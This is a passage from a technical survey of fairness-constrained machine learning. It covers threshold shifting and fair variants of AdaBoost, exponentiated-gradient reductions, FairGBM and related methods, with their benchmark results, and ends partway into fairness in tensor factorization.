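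To choose λ, the algorithm tries different shifts on the training data and keeps the one with the lowest error among those that bring the demographic parity gap within a chosen tolerance. It doesn't retrain the model, so a developer can plot error against the gap for every possible shift and pick a point. The method needs each applicant's protected attribute at the moment of decision, a requirement that Zafar and colleagues had deliberately avoided. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) develops the same idea into randomized mixtures of group thresholds that can approximately satisfy several fairness criteria at once.

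Fish and colleagues also used the theory of margins to prove a bound on the error after a shift. A person's margin is y × conf(x), which is positive when the vote is right and large when it is confidently right. The margin theorem, which Kun (2015) proves in a follow-up to the tutorial, bounds the error on new cases. For any θ between 0 and 1, that error is at most the share of training examples with a margin of θ or less, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. Everyone with a confidence within θ of zero is already included in that share as a possible mistake, so reversing their decisions can't raise the bound. A shift larger than θ raises it in proportion to the number of protected people with confidences between −λ and −θ. The term that depends on the size of the training set can be large for realistic samples, so the theorem is better for explaining why small shifts add little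 error than for predicting how much they add.

### Results on the census data

Fish and colleagues compared the shift with three other ways of closing the gap:

- **Random relabelling** takes a trained model and accepts each rejected member of the protected group with a fixed probability, chosen so that the expected gap is zero.
- **Random massaging** changes the training data instead. It turns unfavourable outcomes in the protected group into favourable ones at random until the groups' recorded rates match, and then trains AdaBoost as usual. In the census data, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women earned more than $50,000, so the method has to relabel about 22% of the lower-earning women as high earners.
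- **Fair weak learning** changes the rule for choosing stumps. Each round picks the stump with the smallest sum of error and demographic parity gap, and the rest of AdaBoost stays the same.

These are the results for AdaBoost with 20 stumps, averaged over ten random splits of the data, with gaps in percentage points:

| Method | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AdaBoost | 15.3% | 18.6 |
| Shifted boundary | 18.2% | 0.1 |
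| Random relabelling | 20.8% | 0.9 |
| Random massaging | 18.6% | 3.8 |
| Fair weak learning | 18.6% | 6.8 |

The shift almost eliminated the gap and had the lowest error of the four fair variants. Predicting a low income for everyone would give an error of about 24%, so the shifted model keeps roughly two-thirds of plain AdaBoost's advantage over that baseline. The shift also almost eliminated the gap for the other two algorithms, reducing it from 17 points to 0.4 for an SVM and from 20 points to 0.6 for logistic regression, but their errors rose to 18.7% and 18.0%.

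An earlier method, a decision tree designed to avoid discrimination, did better, with a published error of 16.0% and a gap of 0.9 points. Fish and colleagues discount this result, saying that the tree's gap varied at least ten times as much between runs as theirs did. Their own results don't support that claim, since the standard deviation was 1.5 points for the tree and between 0.7 and 1.1 points for the shift.

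### Resilience to random bias

Random relabelling is a bad way to make decisions because it randomly chooses which rejected women to accept, regardless of their qualifications. Yet its error of 20.8% and gap of 0.9 points compare well with the 23.0% and 0.2 points of a published method, Learning Fair Representations. We therefore can't distinguish a sensible correction from an arbitrary one by error and gap alone. Random relabelling illustrates Hardt and colleagues' objection that demographic parity ignores who is selected within a group.

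The recorded outcomes may themselves be biased, in which case nobody knows which rejected women deserved acceptance. Fish and colleagues therefore proposed a test in which the correct answers are known, because the experimenter adds the bias. The experimenter gives each person a new feature decided by a coin flip and treats the people with one of its two values as the protected group. The next steps are to change each favourable outcome in that group to an unfavourable one with a probability of 20%, and to train the model on the altered data. The algorithm's resilience to random bias is the share of people in the protected group with originally favourable outcomes whom the model accepts.

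On the census data, plain AdaBoost had a resilience of 44%. Random relabelling raised it only to 47%, because most people picked at random from those rejected are low earners. Shifting the threshold raised it to 55%. The resilience of fair weak learning is unclear, since the paper gives it as 52% in one table and 43% in another.

The measure is limited because it counts only people who should be accepted, so a model that accepts everyone in the protected group scores 100%. Fish and colleagues present it as a minimum requirement, to be read alongside error and gap. The bias it simulates is also unusually simple, because it is random and unrelated to any other feature. Real discrimination may depend on occupation or neighbourhood, and a model that recovers from random bias might not recover from that.

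### Where the shift fails

The results were much less clear on German Credit, where Fish and colleagues compared people under 25 with everyone else. Shifting the threshold reduced AdaBoost's gap from 26 points to 0.3, with an error of 27.5%. Random relabelling left a gap of 3.8 points, but its error was 24.3%, lower than plain AdaBoost's 26.0%. Both methods had a resilience of 86%. It would be surprising if random relabelling really improved accuracy, and the researchers concluded that 1,000 records were too few to support firm claims.

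Shifting the threshold also requires confidences that vary between applicants, and on German Credit the SVM with a Gaussian kernel gave almost everyone the same confidence. This made the shift useless. If every applicant in the protected group has a confidence near −0.2, a shift of 0.1 admits nobody and a shift of 0.3 admits them all. Every training example was a support vector, meaning that it had a non-zero coefficient in the score, which Fish and colleagues took as a sign of overfitting. The kernel was probably too narrow for such a small dataset. A new applicant would then resemble none of the training examples, so every similarity in the sum would be close to zero and the score would be little more than the intercept. The researchers switched to a linear kernel for this dataset.

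A developer can therefore shift an opaque model's boundary without understanding the model, but only if its scores rank people meaningfully. The Gaussian kernel worked well enough on the other two datasets.

The third dataset, Singles, came from a marketing survey, and the task was to predict household income, with gender as the protected attribute. The shift cut AdaBoost's gap from 9.7 points to 1.4, while the error rose from 26.9% to 29.9%. Random massaging did about as well, with a gap of 1.8 points and an error of 28.6%. The paper's best result on Singles, for logistic regression with a shift, is doubtful. Its error, gap and resilience match, to four decimal places, those reported for AdaBoost with a shift on German Credit, so someone probably copied them into the wrong table.

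### Why fair parts do not make a fair vote

Fair weak learning makes each stump fair and lets AdaBoost combine them. The approach should appeal to anyone who hopes to fix a model by understanding its parts, because stumps are easy to read and constrain. It reached a gap of 0.9 points on German Credit, and on Singles it halved the gap with no increase in error. But it left a gap of 6.8 points on the census data and offered no convenient way to trade error against gap.

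Stumps that each accept both groups at the same rate can still produce a gap in acceptance rates when they vote. Suppose three stumps vote on three people from group A and three from group B, and each stump accepts exactly one person from each group. In group A, all three stumps accept the same person, so the vote accepts that person. In group B, each stump accepts a different person, so everyone gets one vote out of three and nobody is accepted. The vote therefore accepts 33% of group A and none of group B. The gap comes from how often the stumps agree within each group, which we can't see by checking them one at a time.

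AdaBoost probably makes this harder to control, because it trains each stump to disagree with earlier ones. It also changes the training weights every round, so a stump that accepts the groups at equal weighted rates may accept them at unequal rates when everyone is weighted equally.

*Fairness Under Composition* (2018) shows in general that classifiers which satisfy group fairness on their own can violate it in combination. Combining unfair classifiers can also produce a fair result. In an example from *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017), one classifier accepts all women and no men, while another accepts all men and no women. Flipping a coin for each applicant to choose between them gives everyone the same chance of being accepted.

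These effects occur in models that people actually build. Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, collected 168 ensembles (models that combine other models), most of them from the data-science site Kaggle. One averaged the predicted probabilities of nine classifiers and had a demographic parity gap of 20.3 points between men and women. Removing two of the nine reduced the gap to 14.8 points, although both were fair on their own.

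AdaBoost had the worst average fairness ranking of the seven kinds of ensemble on all four datasets in the study. Gohar and colleagues attribute this to its stumps, which are the simplest and most readable parts used in the ensembles. A stump uses only the single most informative feature, which is sex when the task is to predict who survived the Titanic. A deeper tree can take other features into account. When the researchers gave AdaBoost's reweighting and its main rival, gradient boosting, trees of the same depth, AdaBoost's reweighting was fairer on three of the datasets, and the difference on the fourth was not statistically significant.

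Fairness can carry over from the members of an ensemble to the ensemble itself under some conditions. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2025) studies majority votes among neural networks that diagnose disease from medical images. Each network had to detect at least a minimum share of the true cases in every group. The majority vote then meets the same minimum if the ensemble is "competent" on each group's true cases, which roughly means that narrow majorities are right more often than wrong. If the networks make their mistakes independently, a minimum above 50% is enough to make the ensemble competent.

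Equal opportunity is harder to preserve, because voting can help one group more than another. Suppose three networks each detect 80% of the true cases in both groups. If their mistakes are independent in group A, the majority vote detects 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of that group's cases. If all three miss the same people in group B, the majority vote still detects only 80%, which creates a gap of almost 10 points. Rystrøm and colleagues regard this gap as less worrying than others, since nobody is worse off than under a single network. That defence works for diagnosis but is weaker when jobs or loans are limited, because one group's gain can then be another's loss.

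### AdaFair: weighting by the whole vote's gap

If the gap belongs to the vote as a whole, it makes sense to measure it there, and *AdaFair* (Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, 2019) does so after every round. It compares the two groups' error rates under the combined vote of all the stumps chosen so far, separately for people with favourable and unfavourable outcomes, and gives extra weight to misclassified people in whichever group has the higher error rate. If the vote so far wrongly rejects high-earning women 12 percentage points more often than high-earning men, each high-earning woman whom the latest stump misclassified gets 12% more weight in the next round, on top of AdaBoost's usual increase.

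Iosifidis and Ntoutsi also tested a version that measured only the latest stump's gap, and the comparison is the most direct evidence for measuring the gap of the whole vote. They scored each model by adding its gap in wrongful rejections to its gap in wrongful acceptances, so that zero means equalized odds. The latest-stump version scored 52 points worse than the full algorithm on Adult, 45 points worse on a larger census dataset, and 15 points worse on both COMPAS and a dataset of bank clients. Its corrections swung widely from round to round, while the full algorithm's settled down.

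AdaFair also guards against models that look fair because they reject nearly everyone. It chooses how many stumps to keep using the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates for people with favourable outcomes and people with unfavourable ones. A model that predicts the same outcome for everyone has a balanced error of 50%. On Adult, AdaFair correctly identified a larger share of high earners than the next-best fair method, by 29 percentage points among women and 22 among men. Its combined gap was about 3 points larger than that method's.

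### Projecting the training weights

AdaFair's adjustments break the calculation behind AdaBoost's guarantee, which relies on the weights being exactly proportional to exp(−y f(x)). Asiaee and Aryan tried to keep a version of the guarantee in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, published in February 2026. Their method uses two sets of weights in each round:

1. Compute AdaBoost's usual weights, q.
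2. Find the weights w closest to q for which the total weight on positive examples (people with a favourable outcome) differs between the groups by at most ε. This step is the projection. Here "closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(w‖q) = Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/qᵢ).
3. Train the next stump on w.
4. Measure that stump's error under q, and use the result to set its voting strength.

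With two groups, the projection multiplies the weights of all positive examples in one group by a single factor, divides those in the other group by the same factor, and rescales all the weights. In Adult, high-earning men make up about 20% of the records and high-earning women less than 4%, so a tight constraint makes each high-earning woman count for much more during training.

Because voting strengths still depend on q, AdaBoost's calculation goes through, with a correction for training each stump on the "wrong" weights. A stump's edge under q can be lower than its edge under w by at most δ = √(KL(w‖q)/2), which Asiaee and Aryan call the fairness cost. If every stump's edge γₜ under w exceeds the cost δₜ in the same round, the training error is at most

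exp(−2 Σ (γₜ − δₜ)²).

The formula expresses how much the fairness constraint hinders learning in the same units as the quality of the stumps. A tighter constraint moves w further from q, which raises δ and slows learning. With no constraint, δ is zero and AdaBoost's original guarantee holds.

In the run on Adult that was meant to validate the theory, however, the theorem's condition fails. With ε = 0.25, the average edge was 0.133 and the average fairness cost was 0.326. The edge must have been smaller than the cost in at least some rounds, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the training error. The underlying inequality held in all ten rounds, but it was too loose to be informative. On average it guaranteed only that the edge under q was above −0.193, which allows for stumps much worse than guessing. The actual average was 0.131, so the projection had barely reduced the stumps' edge.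 Asiaee and Aryan do warn that tight constraints can break the condition.

The theorem also concerns only error. The constraint applies to the training weights, and the paper says plainly that it does not guarantee fair decisions by the finished classifier. Whether the gap narrows is a matter for experiment. The paper compares the method with plain AdaBoost, with a simple method that reweights each combination of group and outcome once before training, and with exponentiated gradient, a general technique for training under fairness constraints. The table gives accuracy and equal opportunity gaps in percentage points, averaged over ten random splits:

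| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | German Credit: accuracy | German Credit: gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 85.4% | 18.5 | 74.5% | 9.7 | 66.9% | 18.8 |
| Reweighting once | 85.3% | 11.5 | 74.9% | 5.7 | 66.2% | 17.9 |
| Projection, ε = 0.25 | 81.1% | 4.3 | 73.3% | 4.6 | 66.9% | 18.8 |
| Projection, ε = 0.10 | 80.4% | 2.9 | 73.5% | 6.3 | 66.0% | 16.9 |
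| Exponentiated gradient | 76.1% | 0.0 | 70.0% | 0.0 | 58.6% | 5.0 |

On Adult, projection cut the gap by more than three-quarters and lowered accuracy by four to five points. On COMPAS it had little effect. At ε = 0.25 the constraint was already satisfied, so the algorithm behaved exactly like AdaBoost, and the tighter setting narrowed the gap by only about two points. The German Credit gaps are not evidence for or against sex discrimination, because the data do not identify applicants' sex.

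Exponentiated gradient had almost certainly collapsed to a constant prediction on Adult and German Credit, which would explain its perfect fairness scores and large loss of accuracy. Its 76.1% accuracy on Adult is what a model would score by predicting a low income for everyone, and its 70.0% on German Credit is what a model would score by calling every applicant a good risk. Both accuracies were also identical to three decimal places across all ten random splits, which would be very surprising for a model that distinguished between people. These rows can't show that projection offers a better trade-off than exponentiated gradient, because the comparison has no working version of that method on either dataset.

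Plain AdaBoost is not a well-matched baseline either, because it always ran for 100 rounds, whereas projection on Adult stopped after 10 rounds at ε = 0.25 and after about 5 at ε = 0.10. Projection stopped early because the new stumps no longer had a positive edge under q. Even without a fairness constraint, a vote of five stumps may accept few people from either group, which would tend to lower both its accuracy and its gap. Stopping plain AdaBoost after 5 and 10 rounds would show how much of the improvement came from the projection, but the paper reports no such test.

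## Gradient-boosted trees: enforcing equal rates during training

Gradient boosting builds a model from small decision trees, adding each new tree to correct the errors of the trees before it. It remains one of the most accurate methods for tables of records such as loan applications. But a model may contain hundreds of trees, and nobody can tell from reading them why it accepts two groups at different rates.

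Changing AdaBoost's training weights guaranteed nothing about the finished model's decisions. Two later methods measure the model's actual rates during training and penalize any gap that is too large, without requiring anyone to understand the trees. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) retrains the whole model every time the penalty changes. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) changes the penalty after every tree, which took about a tenth of the time in the paper's tests.

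### Following the slope of a loss

A gradient-boosted model's raw score f(x) is the sum of its trees' outputs, and the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−f(x)) turns that sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training starts from the same score for everyone and repeats three steps:

1. For each person i, calculate the slope gᵢ of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes as that person's raw score changes. For the usual loss, cross-entropy, the slope is p − y, where y is 1 for a favourable recorded outcome and 0 for an unfavourable one.
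2. Fit a small tree h to the negative slopes by minimizing Σ(−gᵢ − h(xᵢ))².
3. Add a fraction of the tree's output to everyone's score.

Suppose the model gives each of two applicants a 0.3 probability of repaying, and one repaid while the other defaulted. Their negative slopes are 0.7 and −0.3. If the new tree separates them, it raises the first score and lowers the second. If it puts them in the same leaf, it outputs the average, 0.2, and raises both scores.

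Adding the demographic parity gap to the loss does not change the next tree, however heavily the gap is weighted. Acceptance rates change only in jumps, so the gap contributes a slope of zero for almost everyone.

### A price on the gap

A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, is a price on violating a constraint. The model minimizes

loss + λ × (gap − tolerance),

and after each round of training the algorithm updates the price:

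λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (gap − tolerance)).

With a gap of 0.20, a tolerance of 0.05 and a step size of 2, the penalty weight rises from 0 to 2 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.3. If the gap then falls to 0.10, it is still above the tolerance, so the penalty weight rises to 0.4. If the gap then falls to 0.02, it is below the tolerance, so the penalty weight drops to 0.34.

A developer could instead add a penalty with a fixed weight, but would have to guess the weight. Cotter and colleagues prefer constraints because a tolerance means the same thing no matter how many other goals the developer adds, whereas penalty weights can interact in unexpected ways.

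Updating the fairness constraint's Lagrange multiplier requires only the size of the gap between the groups' rates, which anyone can calculate from the model's decisions. The gap's missing gradient is a problem only for updating the model.

### Retraining a sealed learner

Agarwal and colleagues avoid slopes by turning the penalty for unequal acceptance rates into a penalty for each person. Accepting one more person in group A always raises A's acceptance rate by one divided by the size of the group. For a given penalty strength, accepting that person therefore adds a fixed penalty, which any learning algorithm that supports weighted examples can take into account.

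Suppose the two groups are the same size, the model accepts A more often, and the price on the gap is 0.3. Each acceptance changes its own group's rate by twice as much as one mistake changes the overall error rate, because each group is half the population. If a mistake costs 1, accepting someone from A therefore costs an extra 0.6, and accepting someone from B costs 0.6 less. For each person, the cheaper decision becomes the training label, and the difference in cost between the two decisions becomes the weight:

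| Group | Recorded outcome | Price 0.3: label, weight | Price 0.6: label, weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Favourable | accept, 0.4 | reject, 0.2 |
| A | Unfavourable | reject, 1.6 | reject, 2.2 |
| B | Favourable | accept, 1.6 | accept, 2.2 |
| B | Unfavourable | reject, 0.4 | accept, 0.2 |

At the lower price the method only reweights people. At the higher price it also relabels some of them, though with small weights.

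The full algorithm, exponentiated gradient, works as follows:

1. Set one price for A's rate being too high and another for its being too low, and do the same for B. These prices start out equal, so they cancel.
2. Convert the prices into labels and weights.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the result. The learner needs no information about the fairness criterion.
4. Measure the new model's rates. Multiply each price by e raised to the step size times the violation, then rescale the prices so that their total stays below a cap, B. The constraint with the largest accumulated violation gets the highest price.
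5. Add the model to a mixture of all the models so far. Stop if the mixture and the average prices are close enough to balance, and otherwise return to step 2.

"Balance" comes from game theory. One player chooses models to minimize the total loss, and an opponent chooses penalty weights to maximize it. They are in balance when neither could gain more than a small amount, ν, by changing its own choice.

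### The guarantee and the mixture

At balance, the mixture's training error is at most 2ν above that of the best mixture that satisfies the constraints. The balanced mixture's violations exceed the tolerance by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. On new data there is also sampling error, which is larger for smaller groups.

Guaranteeing this can require a very large number of retrainings. For demographic parity with two groups, the bound is 16B² ln(5)/ν² rounds, or about a million when B = 10 and ν = 0.05. Even then, the error could be 10 percentage points above the best possible, and each group's acceptance rate could differ from the overall rate by 11 points more than the tolerance allows. This is a worst case, and Cruz and colleagues ran the algorithm for only ten rounds at a time.

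The output is a mixture of models because there may be no single model that is accurate enough and meets the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, and a small increase in the penalty on the gap makes the learner switch from a model with a gap of 0.08 to a much less accurate one with a gap of 0.02. Flipping a coin for each applicant to choose between them gives an expected gap of 0.05, with an error halfway between theirs. But the same person could apply twice and get different answers. The mixture also produces yes-or-no decisions rather than scores, so a bank can't use it to rank applicants.

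Cotter and colleagues showed how to shrink such a mixture to at most one more model than there are constraints. Agarwal and colleagues offer a version without randomness, which retrains the model over a grid of fixed penalty weights and keeps the best result. The grid has one dimension for demographic parity between two groups, three for demographic parity among four groups, and six for equalized odds among four groups. With six dimensions, trying ten values of each weight would require a million retrainings.

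Agarwal and colleagues first tested exponentiated gradient with logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees on Adult, COMPAS, law students' records and Dutch census data. Within statistical uncertainty, it matched or beat post-processing and two older methods that reweight or relabel the data once. Post-processing reduced the gaps to roughly zero but sometimes made more errors. Exponentiated gradient also lets users choose how large a gap to allow, and it generally does not need the protected attribute when making decisions.

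### When the learner is not an exact optimizer

The proof assumes that the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted number of mistakes in every round. Gradient boosting doesn't do this, because it chooses the splits in each tree greedily, one at a time, and minimizes a smooth loss instead. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (2015) notes that many learning algorithms only approximate such an ideal optimizer.

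If every model's loss is up to s higher than the lowest available, the same proof holds with ν + s in place of ν. Extra rounds reduce ν but not s. The stopping test is also unreliable, because it uses the same learner to estimate the lowest possible loss. A poor learner overestimates that loss, so the mixture can seem balanced when a much better one exists.

A developer can still measure the mixture's gap to check whether its decisions are fair, but loses the assurance that no other mixture would be much more accurate at the same gap. That assurance matters because a model may have a tiny gap simply because it gives everyone the same prediction, as almost certainly happened when exponentiated gradient fell back on constant predictions in the AdaBoost comparison.

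### FairGBM: one price update per tree

Exponentiated gradient builds an entire set of trees, measures its rates and then starts again. Cruz and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, saw that this was wasteful for gradient boosting, which already trains in small steps. FairGBM updates the price after each new tree:

1. Calculate each person's slope as usual, and add the price times the slope of a smooth surrogate for the constrained rate.
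2. Fit a tree to the negative slopes and add it to the model.
3. Count the groups' actual rates at a threshold of 0.5, and use the true gap to update the price.

Suppose a fraud detector should wrongly block legitimate customers at the same rate in two groups. Here y = 1 means fraud and p is the estimated probability of fraud. The surrogate for wrongly blocking a legitimate customer is ln(1 + e^f(x)), which rises smoothly with the score f(x) and has a slope of p. Suppose a legitimate customer has p = 0.6 and the multiplier on the fairness constraint is 0.3. Ignoring an adjustment for group size, the slope of the total loss is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78 if the customer is in the group wrongly blocked more often, and 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.42 otherwise. The next tree is therefore fitted to lower the scores of legitimate customers more strongly in the first group.

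Using the true rate to set the Lagrange multiplier partly solves a problem that affected SVMs, where a model could satisfy the surrogate constraint while its actual rates still differed widely between groups. In FairGBM, the multiplier keeps rising while the actual gap is too large. But the trees are still fitted using the surrogate, so a higher multiplier may change the scores without much reducing the actual gap. Cruz and colleagues wanted a surrogate that never falls below the true rate. Such a surrogate would still not bound the gap, because the gap is one rate minus another, and subtracting one overestimate from another can give an underestimate.

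The approach comes from Cotter and colleagues, who used surrogates only where training needs a gradient. Their theory covers a randomized model, which FairGBM can implement by picking a random number t for each applicant and using only the first t trees. This needs no extra memory, because the final model contains every earlier one. Using all the trees for every applicant gave similar results and avoids random decisions, but it lacks the theoretical guarantee.

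FairGBM produces a score, but the fairness constraint applies only at the threshold used in training. Moving the threshold afterwards could make the groups' rates unequal again. If a bank needs to limit false alarms, Cruz and colleagues recommend adding that limit as another constraint with its own Lagrange multiplier. Training then shifts the scores until a threshold of 0.5 meets the limit.

### The account-opening fraud study

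Cruz and colleagues tested FairGBM on more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a large European bank. About 1% were fraudulent. The bank allowed a model to wrongly block at most 5% of legitimate applicants, and the aim was to detect as much fraud as possible within that limit. The researchers trained the models on the first six months of applications, chose among them using the seventh month, and tested them on the eighth.

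The fairness criterion required the model to wrongly block legitimate applicants under 50 and those aged 50 or over at the same rate. This is equal opportunity, since legitimate applicants are the ones who merit an account. The paper reports the lower rate as a percentage of the higher one, so 100% means the rates are equal. It does not report the gap in percentage points.

The researchers trained 100 models each with FairGBM and with LightGBM, the ordinary gradient-boosting software on which it is built, using random settings. They chose models by a weighted average of fraud detection and the ratio between the groups' rates. These are the test results for two choices of weight:

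| Method | 95% weight on detection: fraud detected | 95% weight: ratio | 75% weight on detection: fraud detected | 75% weight: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 67.3% | 36.0% | 61.1% | 66.6% |
| FairGBM | 66.6% | 80.2% | 65.9% | 87.5% |
| Reductions, grid search | 23.8% | 98.3% | 23.7% | 98.4% |

With a 95% weight on detection, FairGBM missed about seven more frauds per thousand than LightGBM and more than doubled the ratio. With a 75% weight, FairGBM appears to improve detection as well, but only because of how the researchers chose the models. LightGBM has no fairness setting, so they could get a better ratio from it only by picking a less accurate model that happened to be fairer.

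Grid search came close to equal rates but detected about a third as much fraud as FairGBM. Training its models took 21.4 hours, compared with 3.5 for FairGBM and 1.4 for LightGBM.

The researchers left exponentiated gradient out of this test because its mixture gives only yes-or-no decisions, so they could not adjust a threshold to meet the 5% limit. The study therefore shows that FairGBM can work under a constraint that rules out the standard form of exponentiated gradient, but it does not show that FairGBM makes better decisions than exponentiated gradient. FairGBM's developers also ran the test on private data.

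### Public benchmarks

The comparison with exponentiated gradient comes from five tasks that Ding and colleagues built from the American Community Survey. Each has between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. The models had to be accurate while missing positive cases at the same rate among men and women. The table gives test accuracy and the ratio between the two rates, with a 75% weight on accuracy when choosing models:

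| Task: predict | LightGBM: accuracy | LightGBM: ratio | Exponentiated gradient: accuracy | Exponentiated gradient: ratio | FairGBM: accuracy | FairGBM: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 81.1% | 74.6% | 81.6% | 93.8% | 81.7% | 99.3% |
| Employment | 82.2% | 91.1% | 83.0% | 88.4% | 83.1% | 99.4% |
| Change of address | 76.1% | 82.3% | 76.4% | 94.7% | 76.3% | 94.4% |
| Length of commute | 66.6% | 92.4% | 66.2% | 95.7% | 66.9% | 97.6% |
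| Public health insurance | 78.7% | 89.4% | 80.0% | 98.9% | 80.1% | 97.9% |

FairGBM was clearly fairer than exponentiated gradient on income and employment, and the two were close on the other three tasks. On employment, exponentiated gradient had a less equal ratio than unconstrained LightGBM. Enforcing fairness did not reduce accuracy much on any of the five tasks. Even with a 95% weight on accuracy, FairGBM had a ratio of 98.5% on income, compared with 70.8% for LightGBM, and was only 0.2 points less accurate.

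The methods differed more in training time. On the income task, LightGBM took 4.6 hours in total, FairGBM 9.9, grid search 43.8 and exponentiated gradient 99.4, although each had a nominal budget of 100 models. Exponentiated gradient used that budget for ten runs of ten models each, so it covered only ten combinations of settings, compared with a hundred for FairGBM. This may have put exponentiated gradient at a disadvantage.

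### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Both methods now serve as baselines for newer ones. Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026), in *OT-FairBoost*, compared them on census records of 34,003 people in Tennessee. The task was to predict income under equalized odds between men and women, and every method used LightGBM. The researchers measured how well each model ranked high earners above others by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect:

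| Method | Equalized odds gap (points) | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 22.7 | 77.3 |
| Reductions, grid search | 22.2 | 77.1 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 7.4 | 60.6 |
| FairGBM | 9.2 | 76.2 |
| OT-FairBoost | 3.1 | 77.4 |

OT-FairBoost gets a useful slope by comparing the groups' full score distributions. For demographic parity, it matches each person with someone of the same rank in the other group and pulls their scores together. If a person at the 70th percentile of one group scores 0.4 and their match in the other group scores 0.6, training fits the next tree to raise the first score and lower the second. Once the distributions match, acceptance rates are equal at every threshold. But a fixed penalty weight sets the strength of the pull, so a developer can't directly specify how large a gap to tolerate.

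The method's results were less convincing on FairJob, a dataset of more than a million records about job advertisements. The ratio between the groups' acceptance rates rose from 81% to 94%, but the gap barely changed, from 1.35 percentage points to 1.30. The higher group's acceptance rate must therefore have roughly tripled, from about 7% to 23%, so the ratio improved mainly because the model accepted more people. Training on this dataset took 509 seconds with exponentiated gradient, 243 with OT-FairBoost and 12 with LightGBM.

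Exponentiated gradient's poor ranking quality in Tennessee is weak evidence about the accuracy of its decisions, because a mixture of yes-or-no decisions can't rank people finely. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* compares exponentiated gradient with a fair tabular foundation model and shows how much the choice of measure matters. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that learns from many tables in advance and can then make predictions on a new one. On income data from Alabama, with age as the protected attribute, older kinds of model trained with exponentiated gradient had the better trade-off between accuracy and fairness, whether fairness was defined as equal opportunity or equalized odds. When the researchers measured ranking quality instead of accuracy, the foundation model did best overall for sex, race and age.

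*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested the reductions approach on harder data, training models on synthetic records with noise added to protect people's privacy. Exponentiated gradient was the only in-processing method that consistently improved fairness, and the improvement was modest. Grid search had almost no effect, much as in Tennessee.

Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025), in *M²FGB*, object to equalizing rates, the goal both methods share. If a model wrongly rejects 10% of one group and 20% of another, raising the first rate to 15% halves the gap without helping anyone. Their boosting method also updates penalty weights between trees, but uses them to reduce the loss of whichever group is worst off. They prove that when this is the only objective, every group does at least as well as it would under any model with equal losses. The guarantee applies to the ideal solution. In practice,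 they keep some weight on the average loss because a small group's loss is hard to estimate.

For a developer who needs only yes-or-no decisions and can train a model repeatedly, exponentiated gradient is still a strong choice. FairGBM is more practical for lenders and fraud teams that need scores, although Feedzai describes it in the documentation as a research project, supports only Linux and warns that the default settings need tuning. OT-FairBoost did better than both in the Tennessee test, but its own developers ran that test. Gradient boosting is still widely used despite tabular foundation models, and Shilova and colleagues consider it highly competitive where computing resources are limited.

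## Tensor factorization: removing group membership from latent factors

Tensor factorization predicts the missing cells of a table with three or more dimensions by giving every user, product or topic a short list of numbers. Nobody chooses what those numbers stand for, so a recommender built this way can favour one group even though no single number represents group membership. FairGBM and exponentiated gradient penalize gaps between groups in a model's decisions, whereas most fairness research on tensors has tried to remove group membership from these numbers. The first such method made two groups' average ratings almost equal with a modest loss of accuracy. But group membership can still be easy to recover when the averages are equal, for much the same reason a covariance constraint can fail on an SVM's scores.

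### Filling in a three-way table

A tensor is a table with any number of dimensions. Take a table of users by accounts by topics, in which a cell contains 1 if user i recommends account j on topic k. Almost every cell is empty, and the aim is to predict which of the empty ones would contain a 1. The most common factorization, CP decomposition, gives each user, account and topic R numbers and predicts each cell as

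x̂ᵢⱼₖ = Σᵣ uᵢᵣ aⱼᵣ tₖᵣ,

where r runs from 1 to R. Each value of r is a latent factor, with one column of numbers for users (u), one for accounts (a) and one for topics (t). Suppose there are two factors, on which the user has the values 0.9 and 0.2, the account 0.8 and 0.5, and the topic 1.0 and 0.3. The prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75.

Training looks for the values that minimize the squared errors on the known cells. A common algorithm, alternating least squares, fixes two of the three sets of values, solves for the third by ordinary regression, and then moves on to the next set. A table of 589 users, 252 accounts and 10 topics has almost 1.5 million cells, but a model with 20 factors describes it with 17,020 numbers.

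The factors have no meaning assigned in advance. Training optimizes only for accurate predictions, so one factor may combine an interest in sport, a liking for celebrities and the race of the account holders. Doubling a factor's values for every user and halving them for every account leaves all predictions the same. In a two-way table, a developer can even replace the factors with mixtures of them without changing any prediction. Three-way factorizations usually allow less freedom, but even a unique set of numbers doesn't show what each factor represents.

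### What "tensor methods" meant in 2015

Kun (2015), in *what does it mean for an algorithm to be fair*, listed "tensor methods" with support vector machines and boosting as highly opaque techniques. At the time, "tensor methods" often meant a way of learning latent-variable models, which explain data through unobserved variables, such as the topic of a document.

The approach extends the method of moments, which chooses a model's parameters so that the model's averages match those of the data. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) traces this method to Karl Pearson, who in 1894 studied measurements drawn from a mixture of two bell curves. The work explains that the averages of a measurement X and its powers up to X⁶ are enough to determine both curves, even when we don't know which curve produced each measurement.

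Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models*, showed that many latent-variable models share a structure that makes such problems tractable. In their simplest example, each document has one hidden topic h, which occurs with probability wₕ, and each word i appears in documents on that topic with probability μₕᵢ. The probability that a document's first three words are i, j and k is then

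Σₕ wₕ μₕᵢ μₕⱼ μₕₖ.

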